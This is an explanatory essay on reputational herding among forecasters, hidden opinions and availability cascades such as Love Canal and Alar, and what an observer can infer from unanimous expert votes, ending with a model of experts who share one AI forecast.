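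Without correlation, herding works much as it does in an information cascade. Specialists look able by being right, so each gives the answer that seems more likely given everything they know. In the two-signal case, with suitable payoffs, people who want a good reputation make the same choices as people who want the right answer. Correlation can make specialists give an answer they think is wrong, because it adds a reward for agreeing.

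### Reasons to stand out

The second specialist copied partly because he did not know whether he was able. Building on work by Trueman (1994) and by Avery and Chevalier (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen describe how advisers with some private knowledge of their own ability can dissent to show confidence. In the hospital example, a specialist with private reason to think he is more than 67 percent likely to be able would rather contradict the first specialist than copy her. The threshold would be 60 percent if signals were independent. Once dissent looks like a sign of ability, some specialists who are less likely to be able also dissent when they should have agreed, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

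Competition for a prize also encourages people to stand out. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines the two incentives in a model where all forecasters publish at the same time. If the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2 percent, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence that points to 4 percent, her honest forecast is 3 percent.

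If the forecaster cares about her reputation, she has a reason to shade her forecast towards the consensus. An evaluator who assumes she is honest will infer from a forecast of 3 that her private evidence pointed to 4. But she expects growth of 3, so she would like the evaluator to think her evidence pointed to 3, which she can achieve by forecasting 2.5. Evaluators who realize this can no longer trust her exact figure. If she cares only about her reputation, she can credibly convey only the direction in which her evidence points.

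If the most accurate forecast wins a prize that is split in a tie, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate. Her honest forecast has the best chance of being exactly right, but moving it slightly further from the consensus barely reduces that chance and noticeably reduces the number of people she would share the prize with. When all forecasters reason this way, she forecasts about 3.2. The earlier *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) also found that winner-take-all contests spread forecasts out too much.

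Which incentive is stronger depends on whether evaluators judge forecasters on accuracy alone or rank them against each other. Forecasts are honest only when the two incentives exactly cancel.

### Evidence from analysts and economic forecasters

Stock analysts publish earnings forecasts under their own names, and companies later report their actual earnings. Researchers can therefore compare each forecast with the consensus and the reported figure, and relate it to the analyst's later career.

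Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, used forecast records to study which analysts brokerage firms dismiss. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

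Newcomers might stay near the consensus only because they know less and are sensibly learning from others. The dismissals are harder to explain this way. If employers penalise newcomers for boldness as well as for any inaccuracy, newcomers have a reason to conform even when their own evidence is good.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that analysts are more often bold if they are experienced, have a record of accuracy, or work at large firms. Bold forecasts in their data were more accurate than forecasts that followed the herd. Lamont (1995), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economic forecasters also become more radical, but less accurate, as they grow older and more established. The decline in accuracy suggests that some of them depart from the consensus for reasons other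 than better evidence.

*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that established analysts herd strongly after changing employers, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. This would fit a need to prove themselves to new evaluators, although the study suggests that they may be reacting to an unfamiliar workplace.

These comparisons don't show that analysts as a group herd too much, because newcomers can be more conformist than veterans even if both groups exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues describe a test by Bernhardt and others (2006) of whether analysts herd overall. An honest forecast should be too high about half the time, whether the analyst's evidence was above or below the consensus. If analysts shade their forecasts towards the consensus, those with evidence above it will more often forecast too low.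 Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so analysts on average overstated their differences from the consensus. The evidence is mixed, though. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus, as one would expect if analysts usually herd and depart from the consensus only with good reason.

Economic forecasters seem to exaggerate too. Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to 1,318 forecasts of annual US growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. A forecaster who wanted only to be accurate would have given private evidence a weight of 0.13, but the forecasters gave it 0.27. If their evidence pointed to growth three percentage points above the consensus, they typically raised their forecasts by 0.8 points, when accuracy called for 0.4. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence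 could produce the same figures. They also assume that all forecasters start from the same prior belief, which may make the exaggeration look larger than it was.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tried to separate strategy from faulty reasoning using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls about 40 forecasters each quarter. Forecasters who want to stand out should give too little weight to public news and too much to their own information, whereas those who simply overreact to news should give too much weight to both. The forecasters did underreact to public news and overreact to the rest of their information. Their underreaction was strongest for the previous survey's consensus, which shows what rivals think, and weaker for newly published economic data.

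Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years, and found no sign of either error. The Federal Reserve differs from private forecasters in more than its audience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the audience's effect, but the result is what one would expect if competition for attention causes the exaggeration.

Exaggeration can make the group's average more accurate, much as stubbornness did in the urn experiments. Each honest forecast already includes the public information, so averaging the forecasts gives that information too much weight. When forecasters exaggerate, their private evidence has more influence on the average, and their errors largely cancel. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that strategic reporting made the consensus 30 to 100 percent more precise than the average of forecasters' true beliefs. It also made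 forecasters appear to disagree more than they did, since the spread of their true beliefs was 20 to 80 percent smaller than the published spread.

Employers may reward optimism as well as accuracy or conformity. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that analysts who were optimistic relative to the consensus also had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for shares that the analyst's own firm was helping to sell. Similar favourable forecasts could therefore reflect a shared commercial interest rather than copying.

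*Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* tested the reputational motive in a laboratory. Participants traded an asset in sequence, while others acted as employers and set the traders' wages after watching their trades. A sizeable share of traders followed an established trend even when no reputation was at stake, and adding reputational concerns did not seem to increase herding much. A brief experiment may not reproduce the fear of losing a career, but the result is a reason not to assume that professionals conform out of concern for their reputations.

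### Telling reputation from learning

A narrow spread of opinion is not enough to show that experts are herding to protect their reputations. Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasts also cluster when private evidence is poor, because everyone then relies on the same public information. Three other observations are more useful for detecting reputational herding.

**Career stage.** Reputational models usually predict that experts conform most while evaluators are still forming an opinion of them. Newcomers may also conform because they know less, so the best comparison is between junior and senior experts with equally good evidence, or between the same expert before and after getting a secure job. However, in a model by Prendergast and Stole (1996), which Marinovic and colleagues discuss, people who know how good their information is exaggerate when young and become too cautious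 later.

Comparing experts' public and confidential answers can help show whether they are protecting their reputations, because an expert who has only learned from others should give the same answer in both settings. The test works only if the confidential answers are truly anonymous. The Survey of Professional Forecasters does not publish names, yet its forecasts are even more widely spread than those in the *Business Week* survey. Gemmi and Valchev explain that participants, for convenience, submit forecasts they have already given under their own names elsewhere. Hiding earlier answers from the experts does not separate learning from conformity, because it prevents both (see "Speaking order, anonymity and simultaneous answers in expert panels").

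A specialist who cares about his reputation may answer differently depending on whether the truth will come out. Suppose the second specialist has some extra reason, unknown to the evaluators, to be 95 percent sure that the treatment is useless. If he cared only about being right, he would say no. If a trial will soon settle the matter and evaluators take his answer at face value, he expects a reputation of 57 percent from saying no and 35 percent from agreeing. If nobody will ever find out, evaluators can judge him only by whether he agreed with his colleague, so he gets 60 percent for agreeing and 33 percent for dissenting, however sure he is.

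Concern for reputation should therefore distort opinion most on questions that will be settled late or never. Marinovic and colleagues cite a finding by Krishnan, Lim and Zhou (2006) that analysts herd more when forecasting further ahead. But private evidence about the distant future is weaker, so honest analysts would stay closer to the consensus too. A better test would keep the question and the evidence the same and vary only whether the experts expect anyone to check their answers.

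## Concealed opinions and availability cascades in public beliefs about risk

An expert who herds to protect her reputation fears looking incompetent. People also hide opinions that others would find callous or disloyal, and being proved right may not help them in that case. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term preference falsification for when social pressure leads people to state a public opinion that differs from their private one, which they would express in a secret ballot.

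### How one person's reluctance can silence ten

Suppose ten hospital employees all privately think a treatment is useless, but the director champions it. The first will criticize it whatever the others do. The second will do so once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. After the first employee speaks, the second does too, then the third, and soon all ten have criticized the treatment.

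If the second employee's threshold rises from one colleague to two, the first employee still speaks, but nobody follows her, and she remains the only public critic. An anonymous poll would find ten critics in either case, and the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls such an ordered list of thresholds a threshold sequence.

In Kuran's model, thresholds like these arise because people lose approval when they dissent and some of their integrity when they conceal their opinions. Kuran told the writer Yascha Mounk in an interview that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it. For example, an employee might lose 9 points of approval by criticizing the treatment alone, and one point less for each colleague who has already spoken. If she would give up 8 points to be candid, she speaks after one colleague has. If she would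 give up only 7, she waits for two.

Suppose the director becomes slightly more tolerant, so that the penalty for criticism falls by one point for everyone. In the hospital with a single critic, the two employees who were waiting for two colleagues to criticize the treatment now need only one. They speak, the others follow, and all ten end up criticizing it. Public opinion has flipped, but nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new about the treatment.

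New evidence about the treatment can break an information cascade, but employees who are hiding their opinions need to learn what their colleagues really think. An anonymous poll could end their silence by showing them this, even if it provided no new evidence about the treatment.

The flip surprises people because they cannot see one another's thresholds. A hospital where nine of the ten employees were each waiting for all the others to speak would also have exactly one critic, but a slightly more tolerant director would change nothing there. Neither outsiders nor employees could tell the two hospitals apart, since each employee knows only her own threshold. The day before the flip, the eighth employee might honestly predict that she would stay silent. Counting outspoken staff at AI companies raises the same difficulty (see "Public waves of alarm among AI researchers").

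### Revolutions that nobody expected

Kuran developed the model to explain why political revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, publicly insisted that the monarchy was about to fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

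In one of Kuran's worked examples, the opposition starts with no open supporters. If people expect less than 20 percent of the population, weighted by influence, to support the opposition, they stay loyal and its support remains at zero. If they expect more than 20 percent, some join, which persuades others, until support is unanimous. Kuran then supposes that people become privately more hostile to the government. The tipping point falls from 20 to 15 percent, but public support for the government does not change, so discontent can build up without any visible sign.

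The revolution looks inevitable afterwards. People who no longer need to hide their grievances talk about them, and historians can use those grievances to support almost any theory of why the government fell. Kuran argues that this leads historians to overestimate how much anyone could have known beforehand.

If the model is right, discontent alone should be a poor guide to revolt. Kuran cites Snyder and Tilly (1972), who found no correlation between popular discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. That fits the model, but poor measures of discontent would give the same result. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations designed to test whether Kuran's mechanism can explain why revolutions are possible but rare. Such simulations can check the model's logic, but they cannot show that real people have thresholds of this kind, because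 the simulated people follow rules a programmer chose.

There is more direct evidence that people adjust what they say to their audience. In a study by Harber (1998), white students were less critical of essays when they believed the writers were black rather than white. The difference disappeared, and sometimes reversed, when the writers would not see the comments. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, many participants repeated an obviously wrong judgement about the length of a line when everyone else gave it, but far fewer did so when one other person disagreed with the group.

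### How an alarm feeds itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines concealed opinion with two other mechanisms to explain why people sometimes become alarmed about small risks. One is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It leads people to overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which the media report heavily, and to underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma. The other mechanism is learning from what others appear to believe, which most people have to do because they can't test their own soil or water.

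An availability cascade begins when these mechanisms reinforce one another. Suppose a waste dump has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and each neighbour has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The first two see signs of danger and say so. The third sees signs of safety but also calls the dump dangerous, because she does not want to seem callous. If a fourth neighbour takes all three statements as sincere and independent, he will put the chance of danger at 93 percent before considering his own signal. If the third had been candid, his estimate would have been 70 percent.

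The fourth neighbour is genuinely alarmed, and he tells others. People now hear more often that the dump is dangerous, which makes the danger easier to recall and doubts harder to voice. Doubters fall silent, so the next person hears fewer reasons for doubt. Kuran and Sunstein also cite experiments in which repetition alone made a statement seem more valid.

Kuran and Sunstein use "informational cascade" more loosely than the 1992 papers did. They apply it whenever people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, even if those people still give their own evidence some weight. In their account, confidence keeps growing as more people appear to agree, like that of naive observers who count every repetition as new evidence.

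Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start or spread availability cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, politicians, journalists or companies. They publicize striking incidents, compare new problems to notorious old ones, and make critics look ignorant or heartless. Businesses that want to limit lawsuits, for example, publicize unusually large damages awards. Many availability entrepreneurs believe what they say, partly because they spend their time among people who agree with them.

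An availability cascade stops when nobody gains by changing what they say. The resulting belief may rest on little information, as in an information cascade, but social pressure can sustain it despite new evidence. Someone who privately comes to doubt it would face disapproval for saying so and would probably change nothing by speaking up alone. People who grow up hearing only one view may never think of the doubts their parents kept to themselves.

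The same facts can therefore lead to very different public beliefs, depending on which cascade started first. Kuran and Sunstein give this as one reason the French widely accepted nuclear power while many Americans feared it. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) extends the argument to precaution in general. Every precaution creates some risk, so nobody can guard against everything, and people tend to guard against the dangers that come to mind most easily.

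### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school and playground went up there, next to a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed.

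Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings but judged that the levels posed no threat. By then the local press was reporting residents' fears, and stories of burnt children and black sludge were spreading. Health officials responded with figures from controlled studies but did not explain them, and this did not reassure residents.

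Lois Gibbs, a local resident, read the newspaper reports in June 1978 and began taking a petition door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and is Kuran and Sunstein's main example of an availability entrepreneur. She urged residents to tell their doctors about any change in their health, even an increase from three pimples one month to five the next. Later she and other residents took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

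In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move 25 pregnant women and small children out temporarily. Other residents reasonably asked why the dump would harm only these people. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who had re-examined the evidence signalled that people were overstating the danger. Some officials toned down their statements, but residents remained afraid.

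Further research renewed the alarm. Studies presented to Congress in early 1979 pointed to very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. A study that the Justice Department commissioned in January 1980 found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents and was leaked to the press before the EPA had reviewed it. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later reviewers discredited both sets of findings, but at the time anyone who questioned the 1979 data risked fierce criticism.

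The governor also appointed a panel to review the evidence. It endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings had little influence on what followed. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 the amount allocated had reached $13.6 billion. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the publicity began, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

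In 1982 the EPA reported that about 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater from the evacuated area and elsewhere showed no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal. The federal health department judged the emergency zone to be as habitable as comparison areas. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents. Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that nobody had proved that the site posed a significant risk to anyone.

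That conclusion is weaker than saying the site was safe. A few hundred families are too few to reveal a modest increase in a rare disease, so studies of them can rule out a large increase more easily than a small one. Kuran and Sunstein's account of the follow-up studies also relies on a booklet about "the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times", which is unlikely to be based on a thorough search for contrary evidence.

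The case is also better evidence of public alarm than of hidden doubt. Kuran and Sunstein say that officials plainly falsified their views, but report no confidential survey of what officials or residents thought. An official who kept quiet may have privately rejected the alarm or been unsure. Residents had reasons for concern that did not depend on their neighbours, since chemical waste lay beside their homes and the state's health commissioner had called it a "great and imminent peril".

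### Alar

Kuran and Sunstein's second case took only months. Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and about one percent of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In 1989, results from an unfinished study showed more tumours in rodents given high doses of UDMH. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used these results to estimate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned for people to hear the message repeatedly, from many outlets within a short time, until the story acquired "a life of its own".

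By the time the EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, demand for apples had collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the environmental group's figure, and a United Nations panel thought even that was too high. However, Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that Rall and Landrigan (1998) defended the campaign as "based on solid science". The case is good evidence of how quickly an alarm can spread, but whether this alarm was an error remained in dispute.

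### Proposed remedies

Kuran and Sunstein want governments to respond less quickly to public alarm and to notice dangers that the public overlooks. Their proposals, written for the United States, include:

- a congressional committee that would compare risks across many fields and influence spending on them;
- outside scientific review of the evidence behind new regulations, with anonymity for the reviewers because scientists can also feel pressure to agree;
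- wider use of cost-benefit analysis, and a stronger White House office to check regulations and set priorities;
- a public website, preferably independent of government, that would give the best estimate of each risk and explain scientific disagreements.

A rejected rule on child seats in aeroplanes shows how cost-benefit analysis could help. Regulators considered requiring small children to fly in their own safety seats. Analysis indicated that the extra cost would lead some families to drive instead, and because driving is more dangerous, the rule would increase deaths overall.

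Courts could also strike down regulations that plainly do more harm than good. More controversially, Kuran and Sunstein cautiously defend laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They concede that fear of a lawsuit might stop people from reporting real dangers. Such laws might also have made little difference in the Alar case, where apple growers sued over the *60 Minutes* broadcast and lost because they could not prove that its statements were false.

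Another proposal addresses concealed opinion directly by having the website publish anonymous surveys next to surveys in which people answered under their own names. If the anonymous answers showed much less alarm, doubters would learn that others shared their doubts. If the two sets of answers were similar, concealment would be a poor explanation for the alarm.

Expert review and official estimates had limited success in both of the main cases. The governor's panel at Love Canal rejected the frightening reports, but policy did not change, and the EPA's lower risk estimate did not keep Alar on the market. Kuran and Sunstein argue that review might have worked if it had come earlier and received more publicity. But it would also require people to trust the reviewers, which they may be least willing to do during a scare. Governments also make mistakes, and Viscusi and Gayer give examples of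 policies that show the same kinds of behavioural bias as private decisions, as well as political biases.

### Objections to the theory

Repetition, imitation and social pressure also accompany alarms about real dangers, so calling an alarm an availability cascade does not show that it is mistaken. Showing that requires separate evidence about the risk. People are tempted to use the label only for alarms they already reject. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls the theory the most important idea he has encountered in twenty years, and he opens with a quotation from the journalist H. L. Mencken about politicians who frighten the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins.

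Kuran and Sunstein anticipated the charge of one-sidedness. They list the civil rights movement and campaigns for safe sex among their examples of availability cascades, and say that activists who overcome public apathy can do a great deal of good. They add that a reader who thinks the evidence on Alar justified a ban disagrees with them about Alar, not about the theory. This is a fair reply, but they chose their main cases because they thought the public had reacted more strongly than the science justified, so those cases cannot show how often availability cascades mislead people.

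The theory is also better at explaining an alarm afterwards than at predicting one. In the early 1980s the American media were full of warnings about unprotected sex and AIDS, yet late in the decade a significant share of gay men were still taking potentially fatal risks. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this to other influences, such as desire and the norms of particular groups, and admit that they cannot say exactly why these matter more in some cases than in others. Kuran's work on concealed opinion faces a similar difficulty. *The ever‐shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory* (1998), a review of his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, says that preference falsification helps explain both why communism lasted and why it suddenly collapsed. To test this explanation, a study would have to measure private opinion before the collapse.

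Unfounded reassurance can spread the same way as unfounded fear. If people who warn about a danger seem hysterical, those who share their concern will keep quiet, and others will take the silence as evidence of safety. Kuran and Sunstein accept this and say that neglect of serious dangers can cause many early deaths. Their example is second-hand smoke. In the 1970s few Americans thought it harmful, and those who asked a smoker to move risked an angry reply. By the late 1990s smokers risked disapproval if they called it harmless. Opinion had changed much faster than the scientific evidence accumulated, which suggests that social pressure helped sustain both the earlier calm and the later concern.

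A deeper disagreement is about what public fear expresses. An expert who counts expected deaths may rank two risks equally, while other people care whether the victims are children, whether they accepted the risk voluntarily, and whether someone else profited from it. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue that beliefs about risk also reflect people's cultural values, so regulating a risk endorses one contested vision of society over another. On this view, cost-benefit analysis leaves out part of what the public is arguing about. They grant that this omission may be the best defence of Sunstein's approach, because it keeps a divisive conflict over values out of the law, but they prefer procedures that respect different worldviews and still produce rational policy.

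Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted in 1999 that a government could spend more per life saved on pollution from power plants than on bicycle accidents if people still wanted that after learning the facts. They objected only when the preference depended on a factual mistake or on pressure to conform. In practice, such preferences are hard to distinguish from informed ones, because neighbours often share values as well as rumours. A resident of Love Canal might have overestimated her risk of cancer and also resented a company that left its waste where children would play. Correcting her estimate would not have addressed her resentment.

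## What an observer can infer from a run of agreeing experts

The hospital board has heard ten yeses and doesn't know which experts had listened to the others. With p at 0.7, the odds that the treatment works are about 4,800 to 1 if the answers were independent, but the probability is only 84.5 percent if they came from a cascade. If the board thought the two cases equally likely before hearing the answers, the correct probability is 85 percent, lower than the 92 percent or so it might reach by averaging the two.

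Unanimity among experts is itself evidence of a cascade. If the treatment works, ten specialists who answer independently all receive favourable signals only 2.8 percent of the time. Specialists who hear one another all say yes 49 percent of the time, because only the first two need favourable signals. Allowing also for the chance that the treatment is useless, ten yeses are about twenty times as likely from specialists who heard one another. An observer who started with a 50 percent probability that the specialists answered independently should lower it to about 5 percent after ten yeses.

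The table gives the same calculation for other votes, when the board learns only the totals.

| Vote | Treatment works, if answers were independent | Treatment works, if each heard all earlier answers | Treatment works, if the board thought both equally likely | Chance that answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 99.98% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 5% |
| 9 to 1 | 99.9% | 84.5% | 89.6% | 33% |
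| 8 to 2 | 99.4% | 84.5% | 94.9% | 70% |
| 7 to 3 | 96.7% | 84.5% | 95.1% | 87% |
| 6 to 4 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 93% |

An undecided board can be more confident after a 7 to 3 vote than after a unanimous one if it knows that the specialists in the split vote decided independently. It can then be 96.7 percent sure that the majority is right. Ten yeses would justify that much confidence only if the board had been at least 98.7 percent sure beforehand that the specialists had not influenced one another.

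These figures assume that followers always copy. If they ignore a contrary signal only 64 percent of the time, as the Strasbourg students did after two matching guesses, the undecided board can be 96 percent sure after ten yeses. That is still slightly less confidence than an independent 7 to 3 vote would justify.

### When more agreement lowers confidence

With strict copying, the undecided board's confidence peaks at 88 percent after four yeses. Each later yes lowers it, because the board's growing suspicion of a cascade outweighs the evidence that yes adds.

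In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern when the hidden problem is a faulty test. They imagine a Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is right 70 percent of the time, but one pot in a hundred is contaminated and tests positive 90 percent of the time wherever it came from. Five positive results in a row make a British origin 95 percent likely. After ten the figure is 90 percent, and after twenty it is 62 percent, because a run that long probably means the pot is contaminated.

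Gunn and colleagues then apply the calculation to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If one line-up in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, and the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent likely. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three. They see a precedent in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted a defendant whom its judges unanimously condemned. But the Talmud's own explanation is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

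A cascade lowers the board's confidence less than a contaminated test does, towards 84.5 percent rather than 50, because the first two answers are still evidence. Shared evidence lowers it more than a cascade does. Suppose the board thinks it equally likely that the specialists answered independently, formed a cascade, or had all read the same trial and knew nothing else, and that the trial had a 70 percent chance of being right. Ten yeses then make it only 76 percent likely that the treatment works.

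Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting large majorities. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost infallible as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". They prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

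Even that advantage can disappear when people herd. Sgroi, in *Minority Opinion and Herd Behaviour*, argues that group size need not matter when comparing a majority with a minority that has a clear view of its own. For example, a cascade of a thousand specialists and a separate cascade of ten each rest on a net lead of two signals. If they disagree, the board is back at even odds. If they agree, the odds are (49/9)², about 30 to 1, the same as an independent 7 to 3 vote would give. Counting separate lines of opinion is therefore more useful than counting people.

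### What a dissenter reveals

When some specialists have much better evidence than others, a single no can outweigh a long run of yeses. Suppose one in ten has a signal that is right 95 percent of the time, while the others' signals are right the usual 70 percent of the time. Each knows how good their own signal is, but not anyone else's. The first nine say the treatment works and the tenth says it doesn't. An ordinary specialist would have copied the others, so the tenth must be one of the well informed. The tenth opinion therefore lowers the probability that the treatment works from 85 percent to 23 percent.

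In this example, a board that knew only the totals should still side with the majority, which has about a 69 percent chance of being right. The single no may have come from the first specialist, whom a better-informed second specialist then overruled. In other cases the minority is more likely to be right, and Callander and Hörner show that this can be true even of a lone dissenter when most people are well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that an option chosen early tends to attract followers, so an option that remains in the minority was probably chosen late, by someone with strong reasons to reject the popular choice.

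This inference is weaker if some specialists dissent whatever the evidence, because their dissent reveals nothing about the treatment. If a further one specialist in ten always says no, the treatment is 77 percent likely to work after nine yeses and then a no. Without such specialists, it would be 77 percent likely to be useless. The board therefore needs to know how often the dissenter disagrees on other questions and how often she turns out to be right.

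Some people gain by disagreeing with the majority, such as scientists who want to be known for an original position. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025), in *Contrarian Motives in Social Learning*, model people who get a bonus for taking the less popular side. If being right is worth 1 and the largest possible bonus is k, someone facing a unanimous record will agree with it only if she thinks the probability that it is right is at least (1 + k)/2.

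Suppose one such specialist joins a cascade when the public belief is 84.5 percent. If k is 0.5, she needs to be 75 percent sure to say yes. A favourable signal makes her 93 percent sure and an unfavourable one 70 percent, so her answer reveals her signal, but a no from her is only one ordinary piece of evidence. If k is 0.9, she needs to be 95 percent sure, so she says no with either signal and the board learns nothing from her answer.

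The bonus also affects whether people look for evidence. Ivanik and Lukyanov prove that when someone would otherwise follow the majority, a larger bonus never makes private information less valuable to her and may make it worth acquiring, since the information might give her grounds to take the unpopular side. A taste for disagreement can therefore make each dissent less convincing but also add evidence to the record.

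Asking people what they expect others to say is another way to find a well-informed minority. The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also tend to know that others get it wrong, so more people choose Harrisburg than the group predicted. According to PsyPost, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than simple majority votes across topics that included general knowledge and medical diagnoses. The method helps only if people in the minority know something about why the majority is wrong, and a specialist with one unlucky signal does not.

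### Whether better reasoning would help

Even a specialist who reasons that the others may be copying, that they know this too, and so on without limit, cannot always escape the cascade. Baltag, Christoff and colleagues (2013) prove this in *Logical Models of Informational Cascades*.

One analysis of the laboratory game in which players draw a ball and guess the urn uses a logic that tracks what each player believes about the others' beliefs, at every level. The model starts with a list of possible situations, each a combination of an urn and the balls drawn so far. A private draw splits every situation in two, because the other players didn't see the colour. A public guess then removes the situations in which the player would have guessed differently.

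When the first two players both guess the mostly white urn, everyone can infer that both drew white balls. They can infer nothing more from later guesses. After the first two guesses, it is common knowledge that a cascade has formed, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The players can tell exactly which guesses were uninformative, but not which balls the later players drew.

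Real people may not calculate like this, so Baltag and colleagues built a second model in which players only count the pieces of evidence for each urn. The cascade starts at the same point. They also discuss an experiment by Anderson and Holt that tried to separate the two ways of reasoning. The first urn held six white balls and one black, and the second held five white and two black. Drawing a black ball doubled the odds on the second urn, while drawing a white ball raised the odds on the first by only a fifth, so one black ball outweighed three white ones. More choices fitted Bayes' rule than simple counting, but too many fitted counting to ignore it.

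The proof also assumes that the players agree about how reliable everyone's evidence is. A specialist who thinks her own signal is 70 percent reliable and everyone else's only 60 percent would follow her own unfavourable signal after two yeses, but not after three that she took to be independent. Mild distrust can therefore delay a cascade that perfect reasoning would not prevent. *Informational Cascades Under Variable Reliability Assessments*, a later Amsterdam thesis, studies such differences in trust formally and empirically.

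Baltag and colleagues call these cases "epistemic Tragedies of the Commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin when each grazes as many animals as he likes. The comparison slightly overstates the harm followers do, since they fail to improve the public record but don't make it worse.

Whether the experts are blameless depends on what they were asked to do. A specialist with an unfavourable signal after two yeses is right to believe that the treatment works, and should answer yes if the board wants her best guess. But she could add that her own cases pointed the other way and that she is approving the treatment mainly because her colleagues did. If she could easily have said this and didn't, she shares some responsibility for the group's error. If the form allowed only a yes or a no, the responsibility lies mostly with whoever designed it.

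Secret guesses or shared evidence would stop the cascade in the urn game. Baltag and colleagues are less hopeful about real deliberation, because people often don't know which of their experiences are relevant, and sharing all of them would take too long. They conclude that the only sure protection is a significant number of "irrational" people who ignore what others say. Ignoring others is irrational only if each person's aim is to be right herself. A specialist who cared more about the board's decision than about her own accuracy could rationally give the answer her own evidence favours.

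### When many experts consult the same AI

Experts who have not heard one another can still lack independent evidence if they all consult the same source. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) modifies the basic model so that some people see a shared AI forecast instead of an independent signal, and nobody else can tell who used the AI.

Experts who share an AI forecast tend to give the same answer, so long runs of agreement become more common. But rational observers know this and discount the runs, so some people keep using their own evidence for longer. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how accurate the AI is compared with an independent expert, whose signals are again right 70 percent of the time.

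If the AI is less accurate than the independent experts, its users start copying the record before the others do, and nobody learns what the AI forecast. Wrong cascades are then more likely than in the basic model, no matter how few people use the AI. Under the coin-toss rule for ties, a small share of AI users can instead reduce the risk, but the risk rises again once AI users make up more than half the group.

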